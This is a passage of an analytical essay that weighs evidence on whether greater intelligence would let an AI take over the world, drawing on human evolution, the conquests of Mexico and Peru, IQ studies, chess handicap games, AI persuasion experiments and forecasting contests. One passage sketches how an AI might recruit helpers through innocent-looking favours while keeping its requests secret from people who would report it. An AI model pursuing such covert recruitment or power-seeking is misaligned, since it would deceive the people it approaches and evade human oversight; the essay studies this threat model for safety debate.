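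This clears up the misunderstanding about biology, but it also makes their position harder to test. *AI is not normal technology*, a later reply on LessWrong, objects that if the human side always includes the best AI, then any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. It also gives two cases in which speed was not the obstacle: theorem proving and predicting the shapes of proteins. In the second case, people had been stuck at about 40 percent accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

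The protein example shows that a human plateau can lie far below the real limit. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it also supports the claim that somebody has to gather the knowledge first. A team of a person and an AI can remain unbeatable after the person has stopped contributing anything, as happened in chess. The person keeps their power only if they can still refuse the AI's advice and can tell when they should.

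Alexander is right that nothing about human evolution sets the upper limit of performance at our level. But some tasks leave little or no room for improvement, such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. Both sides are guessing about how much room there is in politics and persuasion.

Even if greater intelligence can improve predictions only slightly, the improvement may be useful. A casino with a single-zero roulette wheel gets rich by keeping an average of only 2.7 percent of what its customers bet. An AI that predicted share prices or people's reactions very slightly better than anyone else could profit in the same way. But the casino needs many bets and customers who keep coming back, while an AI with a similarly small edge would have to win a contest for control of the world on its first attempt.

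## Evidence from human history and from differences between people

The best-known evidence that intelligence brings power is humanity's position among the animals. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a long arms race in which predators evolved claws, prey evolved shells and venom, and no species ever won outright. Early humans had soft bodies and none of these weapons, yet their descendants built nuclear bombs and walked on the Moon. An observer on the savanna would have found the idea absurd, since human fingers are too weak to break a tree and far too big to handle DNA.

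He aims the story at people who think an AI would be harmless without a body, a gun or a bank account. He writes that they say intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees", and ask where an AI would get money, as if the first humans had found dollar bills in the forest. Human minds produced both guns and money, which means that much of what the minister has and the prisoner lacks is a product of thought.

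That is true over a long enough period, but no single mind produced a gun. Gunsmiths depended on metalworkers and miners, and all of them had learned from people long dead. The story shows that intelligence can create resources where there were none, but not that one system, or one group of copies, could do so quickly while people tried to stop it.

### Modern brains without modern power

David Chapman objects in *Better Without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture changed, and he thinks better brains almost certainly played no part in the industrial revolution. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, while farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. People spent roughly 94 percent of their history without either.

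Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. Before farming began, people with fire, spears and sewn clothes had spread to every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But his main point holds, because as far as anyone can tell, a child born 50,000 years ago could have learned to fly an aircraft if she were raised today.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich says he thinks people differ from other apes mainly because they copy one another closely enough for a useful discovery to outlive its discoverer. Each generation adds a little, until a group has boats, poisons and recipes that none of its members could have invented alone and that many of them can't explain. Bodies then adapt to the culture. Cooking, for example, let people manage with smaller guts, which left more energy for larger brains that could learn more culture.

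Henrich supports this with stories of explorers who were well equipped but lacked local knowledge. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo but apparently not how to make it safe, and they wasted away while eating large amounts of it. Burke and Wills died, but King lived with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party found him.

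More intelligence might not have saved Burke's party, because the harm from the food builds up slowly and isn't noticeable after the first meal. They also lacked the goodwill of the Yandruwandha, since Burke had fired a shot to drive some of them away.

Groups can also lose knowledge. Henrich describes how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many older members of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors' brains had not changed, but they could no longer build kayaks, and they regained the skill only when other Inuit arrived about forty years later.

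In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tests involved copying a solution, following a pointing finger and working out what somebody was trying to do. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right on the physical tests, and the orangutans got 59 percent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 percent right and both kinds of ape got about a third.

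This fits Henrich's account well, because small children reason about objects no better than chimpanzees but learn from other people far better. But a ten-year-old would also far outperform any chimpanzee on the physical tests, and the experiment can't show how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from continued brain development. The apes also had to interpret signals from experimenters of another species.

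Katja Grace applies the same idea to AI in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Grace attributes Bob's power to the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, and to institutions such as banks, but hardly at all to his own intelligence. She concludes that human-level intelligence alone achieves almost nothing, only "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

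Human dominance over other animals is also only one case. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases and finds no pattern. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and the cleverest animal in a region doesn't usually control it. Grace adds that elephants don't rule gnats. If power rose steadily with intelligence, we would expect each species to dominate the less intelligent ones. Instead, humans are far more powerful than all other species, which suggests that they crossed some kind of threshold.

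### Can it happen twice?

Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, and that nobody can repeat it. If the step was learning to accumulate knowledge, humans have already taken it, so an AI could accumulate knowledge faster but couldn't be the first to do so.

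Yudkowsky had considered this objection at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). One answer he discusses is that culture requires a certain level of intelligence. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Henrich could accept this, since in his account brains and culture developed together. This means that neither intelligence nor culture alone can explain human power.

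Another answer is that people may be only just over the threshold. They pass on skills slowly, through speech and practice, and every child has to start from the beginning. Thousands of brilliant AI systems could copy complete skills directly from one another.

Yudkowsky also gives a counterargument, which is clearer in a simple model where a group's strength is its number of members multiplied by the share of their knowledge that they manage to pool.

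| Group | Share pooled | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million individuals | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 individuals | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 individuals | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million individuals | 1% | 1,000,000 |

In this model, a thousand individuals who pool a little knowledge beat any number who pool none, but even if they pooled everything, they would lose to 100 million who pool a little. To beat humanity, AIs would therefore need something like the numbers that Karnofsky expects, as well as better knowledge sharing.

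Yudkowsky doubts that improvements in sharing knowledge stop bringing benefits so early. The printing press came long after speech and writing, but it seems to have brought larger gains than either. He is also "extremely skeptical" that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. The doubt is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that another threshold exists or that an AI would reach it soon.

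He uses fossils as evidence of how much added intelligence helps. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about 20 percent of the body's energy. If more thinking had stopped being useful to our ancestors, their brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, just as someone whose rooms are bright enough spends less on electricity after buying better bulbs. Brains grew instead, so the benefits of more thinking must have outweighed its drawbacks for a long time.

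He acknowledges that this may not apply to recent evolution, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today. The argument also measures returns by the number of surviving descendants, which is very different from power over the world. If Henrich is right, larger brains were useful partly because there was more culture to learn, so the gains from brain size would depend on what other people already knew.

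An AI doesn't need to repeat 200,000 years of human history, because it can read what people learned. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that language models take in far more text than anyone could read. Another points out that a person who had the necessary computers and code in 1950 might have achieved little with them, because there was no internet to learn from. An AI today therefore starts with most of what Bob inherited from earlier generations, which makes it much more dangerous than Alice.

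But not all knowledge is in writing. Grace gives the example of a factory owner who benefits from the ideas of the people who built the factory but can't state those ideas. Similarly, someone who had read every book in Melbourne in 1860 might still have died at Cooper Creek. Bob's power also depends on whether people employ him, listen to him and recognize his rights, and an AI can't get any of these by reading.

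A machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky, who wrote the reply, sees no strong reason why a machine couldn't surpass human scientific reasoning in a similar way. But most sciences, unlike Go, depend on slow experiments, so Narayanan's objection about chess applies here too.

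### A few hundred men in Mexico and Peru

Large differences in power have also appeared between human groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* project, discusses three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was replying to people who thought that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined, or much faster growth for a while.

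Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but he seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years. Kokotajlo thinks modest advantages in technology and strategy made these victories possible. He says that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

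The usual reply is that the Europeans had a lot of help. Kokotajlo himself estimates that local allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, who also sheltered the Spaniards after the Aztecs drove them out of the capital in 1520. That year, Cortés also defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and most of its men joined him, adding more men than he had started with. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war.

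Kokotajlo can fairly answer that recruiting allies was part of the skill. Cortés found out who hated the Aztecs and used it, and an AI might do the same with rival companies or governments. But the Tlaxcalans also had their own reasons to use Cortés, and he could not have created their army by persuasion if they had not already been at war with the Aztecs. The conquest shows what a small group of outsiders can do to a divided society when its members each hope to benefit from helping them.

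Smallpox also helped the Spanish, killing a large part of the Aztec capital's population, including an emperor, before the final siege. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque was attacking ports, which he could bombard from ships and supply by sea, and he still failed to take Aden in 1513. In tropical Africa, where local diseases killed the newcomers, Europeans mostly stayed near the coast until the nineteenth century. The contrast with the Americas suggests that disease mattered a great deal in the conquest of inland empires, though the two regions differed in many other ways.

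Kokotajlo also picked three expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons. Only four of them lived to reach Mexico. To find out how often a small force wins, we would have to count all such expeditions. The written record is also biased. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards wrote many letters and memoirs in which they presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they fought.

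Nobody has shown that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. The Spaniards had inherited different knowledge, including how to make steel and build ocean-going ships, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The conquests therefore fit Henrich's account at least as well as the argument from intelligence. They refute the idea that the side with more people and wealth always wins, but they don't show what greater intelligence adds when both sides have the same knowledge and weapons.

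### Test scores, pay and high office

Studies of individuals come closer to measuring the effect of intelligence itself. They compare scores on cognitive tests with income, wealth or office, which are rough indicators of power.

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich*, used a long-running survey of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. A textbook figure from Macmillan gives the correlation between test scores in youth and later income as 0.30 among 7,403 participants, which means that test scores account for about 9 percent of the variation in income (0.30 squared). After adjusting for other factors, Zagorsky found that each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. Live Science, using a slightly lower minimum per point, reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ.

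Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. In Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), he goes further, saying that IQ "has really no relationship to your wealth". That is too strong, because failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none. The adjustments may also hide part of the effect. If intelligent people stay in school longer, some of the benefit of their intelligence will show up as a benefit of schooling. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that, beyond a certain point, each further year of schooling went with over $2,200 more in net worth.

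*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their cognitive scores on a compulsory military test. Overall, men with higher scores earned considerably more. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability stopped rising and stayed around one standard deviation above the mean, a level that roughly one person in six exceeds. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Linköping University (2023) similarly reports that cognitive ability didn't explain the differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament.

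The modest average among top earners is to be expected, because income has many causes and people with extreme incomes are usually less extreme in any one of them. If ability and income had a straight-line relationship and a correlation of 0.4, the top 1 percent of earners would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability. The plateau is surprising, however, because a straight line would keep rising.

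The plateau may not exist everywhere. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the relationship gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at how able high earners are or at how much able people earn. The University of Amsterdam (2023) points out that the Swedish study covered only men, one country and cognitive skills. About 4 percent of men get the highest score on the Swedish military's nine-point scale, so a study that uses this scale can't distinguish a good engineer from John von Neumann.

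Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used test results for more than a million Swedish men from the same military programme in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. He was in the top 5 percent on a combination of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and social skill. But managers who had better combinations and never ran a large company outnumbered the chief executives of large companies by more than a hundred to one.

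Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) found that Sweden's local politicians and members of parliament were on average clearly more intelligent than the people they represented, even after taking family background into account. Members of parliament averaged a little over 6 on the nine-point scale, where the average man scores about 5. That difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation places the average member above roughly three quarters of men.

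Intelligence therefore helps people reach positions of power, as the weakest of the four claims says, but it doesn't by itself determine who gets there, and most highly intelligent people never come close. Grace adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world", and that people often get rich by displaying their intelligence, as comedians and songwriters do, rather than by using it to make decisions. Her list leaves out the founders of technology companies, who now own several of the world's largest fortunes.

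The connection is weak partly because people with power can hire others who are more intelligent than they are. A minister who can't follow an economic model employs economists. If AI makes intelligence cheap to rent, people who already have money and authority can rent it too, as long as the systems do what their users want. We can't infer from the data on individuals what would happen if the systems didn't do what their users want.

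### Do the benefits go to groups?

Differences in intelligence may have larger effects between societies than within them. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average IQ matters far more than an individual's own. Within a country, one additional IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher pay, while one additional point in the national average goes with about 6 percent more output per person. Over ten points, these differences compound to about 10 percent for the individual and 79 percent for the nation.

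Jones suggests several reasons. People with higher scores tend to save more and to cooperate more in repeated games, and they may make better-informed voters. In some kinds of work, one person's mistake ruins everyone else's work, so a skilled worker is worth much more among skilled colleagues. On this view, much of the benefit of a person's intelligence goes to other people, and studies of individual income would miss it.

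The national data are in serious dispute. Many of the figures come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, whose 2002 book ranked 185 countries but had test results for only 81. They estimated the rest from the results of other countries, often neighbouring ones. Some of the samples were very small or unrepresentative. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the evidence for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, they found an average IQ of about 82, where Lynn had claimed less than 70, and they doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Western countries.

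Wealth may also cause higher scores, because richer countries have better food, health care and schools. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to explain. Jones also uses international school tests, which have much better samples, but these partly measure the quality of schooling. So we can't treat the 6 percent figure as the effect of raising a country's intelligence alone.

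Even if Jones is right, both sides of the debate can use his argument. It suggests that studies of individuals underestimate what a large population of cooperating AIs could do. But in his account, people benefit from intelligent neighbours by trading and cooperating with them, which is very different from one group overpowering another.

A large group doesn't always outthink an individual, either. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online, guided by several strong players. MIRI takes this as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently. But one person can keep a whole game of chess in mind, unlike the work of the Manhattan Project, which nobody could have done alone.

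Grace points out that corporations pursue their own goals and can do things far beyond any individual, but people don't generally expect them to destroy humanity. She argues from this that the standard case for AI catastrophe proves too much. A defender of that case can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. Some of those protections would disappear if AI systems replaced the employees.

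### How far does the human range reach?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that if brainpower determined what someone could achieve, people with exceptional IQs would take over the world, and they don't. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says we can learn little about machines from this, because humans occupy "one tiny little dot" in the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and it did not run 10,000 times faster.

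Yudkowsky supports this with an argument about genes. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If people inherit them independently, only about one person in 1,000 will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. He concludes that complex abilities must be nearly universal, and that von Neumann had a better version of the ordinary human brain, not a different kind. He also objects that, by Chollet's reasoning, the failure of brilliant chimpanzees to build rockets would prove that people can't reach the Moon.

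Grace doubts that people are so alike in what they can do. The best and worst human chess players differ by about 2,000 rating points, and a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven. By one rough estimate she cites, amateurs are between 400 and 2,800 points better than a player who moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but beat the world champion only in 1997. If the range of human ability were tiny, computers should have crossed it much faster.

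Both may be right, because people with very similar brains can end up with very different skills after years of practice. But Grace's example shows that "people are nearly identical" is not a sufficient answer to the data on income and office. Differences between people are large enough to decide almost every game between a master and a beginner, but they explain only a small part of why some people become rich or powerful.

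IQ scores don't extend to superintelligence, because they measure a person's rank among people. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, and a score of 1,000 has no real meaning. Multiplying Zagorsky's $616 per point by 1,000 therefore can't be used to estimate what a superintelligence would earn. Evidence from the human range also can't show whether abrupt changes lie beyond it, just as water and olive oil both change gradually between 20 and 90 degrees, though only water boils at 100.

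History can't settle the matter either, because it offers so few independent cases. Only one species has developed advanced technology. The three conquests Kokotajlo discusses all took place within about 25 years, under Spanish or Portuguese commanders. Jones's data cover many countries, but many of these are neighbours with a shared history, so each adds less information than it seems to. The winners in all these cases were also humans who needed food, sleep and each other's help, so the evidence may not apply to an AI without those needs.

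## Controlled tests: chess handicaps, persuasion, forecasting and laboratory work

Unlike a historian, an experimenter can choose what each side starts with and repeat the contest. Chess players have done something like this for centuries by giving odds, which means that a much stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the first move. Yudkowsky's argument from Kasparov was about games with equal pieces, while odds games measure how far skill can make up for having fewer.

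### How much is a rook worth?

The strongest players are now programs, so the programs give the odds. In January 2016, a program called Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the ten best players in the world. ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) lists Komodo's rating as 3368 and Nakamura's as 2787. Players earn these Elo ratings from their results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the points will be shared, with a draw counting as half a point each:

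E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the stronger player's rating lead, and E is the share of the points that player can expect. With a lead of 581, Komodo could expect about 97 percent in even games, leaving Nakamura about 3 percent. But Komodo gave up a pawn in each of the first two games and the difference between a rook and a knight in the third, and it let Nakamura start the fourth with three free moves. Nakamura drew the first three games and lost the last, scoring 37.5 percent of the points. Four games is a small sample, but in 2020 Komodo played without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost five games out of six.

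In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 played Stockfish, another top program, after giving it larger handicaps. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen, but only one of about fifty without a rook. The amateur concluded that some gaps in resources are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, and that this might be true of a conflict between people and an AI.

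Readers pointed out that Stockfish was a poor test of what skill can do, because it looks for the moves that would work best against a perfect opponent. A side without its queen loses to perfect play whatever it does, so Stockfish gives little preference to moves that set traps an amateur would fall into.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, then trained versions of it for odds games. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that these versions trained against networks that imitate human players, so they could learn which complications confuse people. The results were very different. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. Kaufman isn't a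 neutral observer, because he helped write Komodo and runs the Leela bots on his home computers.

Those were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes for all their moves. People do much better with more time. Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, lost six of 14 games in a match against Leela, which played without a knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten games that gave each player three minutes plus two seconds a move. Joel Benjamin then played eight slow games at the same handicap. Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match, according to Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

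The best data for an exchange rate between skill and material come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Seventeen strong players, with an average rating of 2166, played 31 games against Leela without a rook. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points to 9. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating lead that would normally produce this score:

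D = 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

Leela without a rook therefore played like someone with a rating of about 2166 + 155 = 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. With all its pieces, Leela had a rating of 3623 in the engine championship that *Leela Chess Zero vs Stockfish* describes, so playing without the rook lowered its rating by about 1,300 points. The formula predicts that the average player in Jerusalem would take about one point from Leela in 4,400 games without the handicap, but these players took nine points in 31 games with it.

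The figure is rough. With only 31 games, sampling error alone means Leela's true level could be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. The rating of 3623 comes from games among programs and may not match the human scale. In Jerusalem, Leela also moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer, so some of the 1,300-point difference may be due to reduced thinking time rather than the missing rook.

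The rate also depends on how well the player with the extra pieces can hold on to them. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 92. If the same is true of other conflicts, humanity's armies and factories would count for less than their size suggests when the people in charge often make mistakes.

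Skill does stop being enough at some point. The Leela Chess Zero report estimates the rating a person needs to score 50 percent in slow games:

| Leela plays without | Human rating needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One knight | about 2600 |
| A rook | about 2400 |
| Two knights | about 2000 |

For comparison, a player must reach a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, and the world's best player is rated about 2850. Even a near-beginner can beat the engine when it starts without its knights and bishops. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, won after about nine attempts. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however well they play.

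All these limits depend on how long the human has to think. In blitz, Leela without a rook scored 44.5 points out of 59 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. In the slower Jerusalem games, the figure was 2321. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so the drop of nearly 600 points came from giving the humans more time. In the fastest games, even a queen may not be enough of a handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won 20–14 after a losing first day. This fits Katja Grace's suggestion that an AI's advantage would be clearest where events move too fast for people to consult anything.

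Estimates of how large a handicap is safe can quickly become outdated. In 2020, a knight was far too large a handicap for Komodo to give a grandmaster. A few years later, one of the best players alive lost 14–2 to a chess program with the same advantage, although in faster games. The developers had found a way to exploit human weaknesses, a skill neglected in earlier programs.

The odds bots also benefited from a great deal of feedback. By December 2025 they had played more than a million games against people on the website Lichess, and their developers could keep whatever worked. An AI trying to seize control of the world might rehearse parts of its plan, such as persuading strangers, but it couldn't fail at the whole plan and try again.

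### Talking people round

An AI with only an internet connection would need people to do things for it, so its prospects would depend heavily on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

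In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each then had a typed conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them to support the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

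Some of the human persuaders had finished in the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in these groups could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
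|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. It may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. No person's estimated persuasive effect exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the groups that talked to humans.

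Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, more claims went with more persuasion, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false information.

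So the AI won roughly as a debater would who knew a vast number of facts and could type a page in a second, rather than by finding uniquely persuasive words for each listener. Being able to select 37 relevant claims is still a real cognitive advantage, but the result gives little support to the idea that an AI could understand people so deeply that they couldn't resist it.

The fourth experiment tested action by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. On average, the canvassers raised 7 pence more per person than the control group gave, and the AI raised 21 pence more.

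Giving 21 pence to a children's charity is barely a sacrifice, and it isn't clearly against the donor's interests, since the donor may care more about the children than about the coins. Counting every loss of money as harm would make buying a sandwich harmful. If we count only choices that people would reject if they understood the facts, we would need evidence that donors regretted giving, which the experiment wasn't designed to collect. A real test would involve persuading people to sign bad contracts or hand over their passwords, and no ethics committee should approve a proper version of it.

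The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it. Repeated conversations might sustain the effects, but these experiments did not test that.

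All of this falls far short of command. A person who gives orders to soldiers or employees expects nearly all of them to obey, even when they would rather not. More than half of the AI's opponents remained unconvinced about the policy, even though they were volunteers paid to read its messages and supporting the policy required no sacrifice from them.

Averages can mislead, though, because an AI may not care who helps it. As a made-up example, suppose one person in 1,000 would do a dangerous favour for an articulate stranger and one in 100 would report the request. An AI that approached 5,000 people would find about five helpers, but about 50 people would report it. Secrecy therefore matters a lot, and an AI does best with favours that look innocent, such as collecting a parcel, because nobody has a reason to report them. It has a much harder time if it needs help from a specific person,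 such as the guard of a particular door.

Hackenburg and colleagues worry more that AI's skill at persuasion would add to the power of people who are already powerful. Large companies, campaigns or governments could replace their professional persuaders with AI systems that do the job better, and the firms that build those systems could decide which positions they argue for.

### Forecasting against people

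Strategy depends on knowing what will happen next, so an AI that forecast world events far better than anyone else would have a large advantage. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, where anybody can give probabilities for a few dozen questions about politics, economics and other news. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth. In 2026, an AI system won the cup for the first time.

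Luck plays a large part in winning a forecasting cup, so a win is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, even though it means beating hundreds of people, some of them excellent. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability of 70 percent, a perfect forecaster says 70 percent and a decent one says 60.

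| | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Forecast of 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The perfect forecaster is ahead by only 0.01 on average, and does worse than the decent one three times in ten. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 300 independent questions of this kind. Metaculus uses a different formula, but it has the same problem. Winning a single cup doesn't show that a forecaster is the best in the field, although systems that keep finishing near the top are unlikely to be just lucky.

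An AI also has more time to spend on its forecasts than most human entrants, who have jobs. Cup scores depend on how good a forecast is throughout the time a question is open, and a program can reread the news on every question each day. That diligence is useful in the real world too, but it doesn't require seeing further ahead than an attentive expert.

AI does less well against the best human forecasters. In Metaculus's contests between bots and small teams of professional forecasters, the professionals were clearly ahead in mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which tests AI models on a large and regularly renewed set of questions, found that the best models had overtaken the typical member of the public but trailed superforecasters by about 20 percent. At the recent rate of progress, the models would take about a year to close that gap, and would catch up by mid-2027 according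 to a straight-line projection made in 2026.

Progress may not stay linear, because it should slow as forecasters approach the limit that chance sets on accuracy. Nobody knows where that limit is. AI will catch up with superforecasters and then stay roughly level with them if they are already close to the limit, but it will overtake them without slowing if they are far from it.

### How two predictions have fared

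These results bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions from 2025, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction still stands, but it looks less safe than it did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies it particularly to teams with simple tools. The Cup winner beat individuals, and matching superforecasters would not count as meaningfully outperforming them. An AI would fairly refute the prediction if it beat a team of superforecasters equipped with their usual software by a clear margin over several hundred questions. That could happen within a few years.

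The persuasion prediction also holds if read literally, because a small donation to charity isn't an act against the donor's interests. But the reasoning behind it, that the best people were already close to the limit, fits the evidence poorly, because an AI shifted opinions about 50 percent further than champion debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Typed persuasion turned out to be another task in which speed gives a large advantage, and Narayanan and Kapoor had expected few such tasks outside games.

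They can fairly object that Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and didn't let the human persuaders type while waiting for an answer. Both rules were sensible, because otherwise people could have pasted in text from a chatbot. But the rules also excluded a team of debaters with a searchable file of prepared arguments, which is the sort of simple tool the prediction allows. Such a team might close much of the gap, and nobody has tried it. People may also do better in speech, where an AI can't deliver 294 words in a second, or with listeners who already know and trust them.

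### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work requires hands, unlike chess, conversation and forecasting, which take place in words or symbols. It matters here because some of the feared scenarios involve an AI that gets people to make something dangerous for it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI systems helped people with almost no laboratory experience. The 153 novices worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters turned off. The others had the internet without AI.

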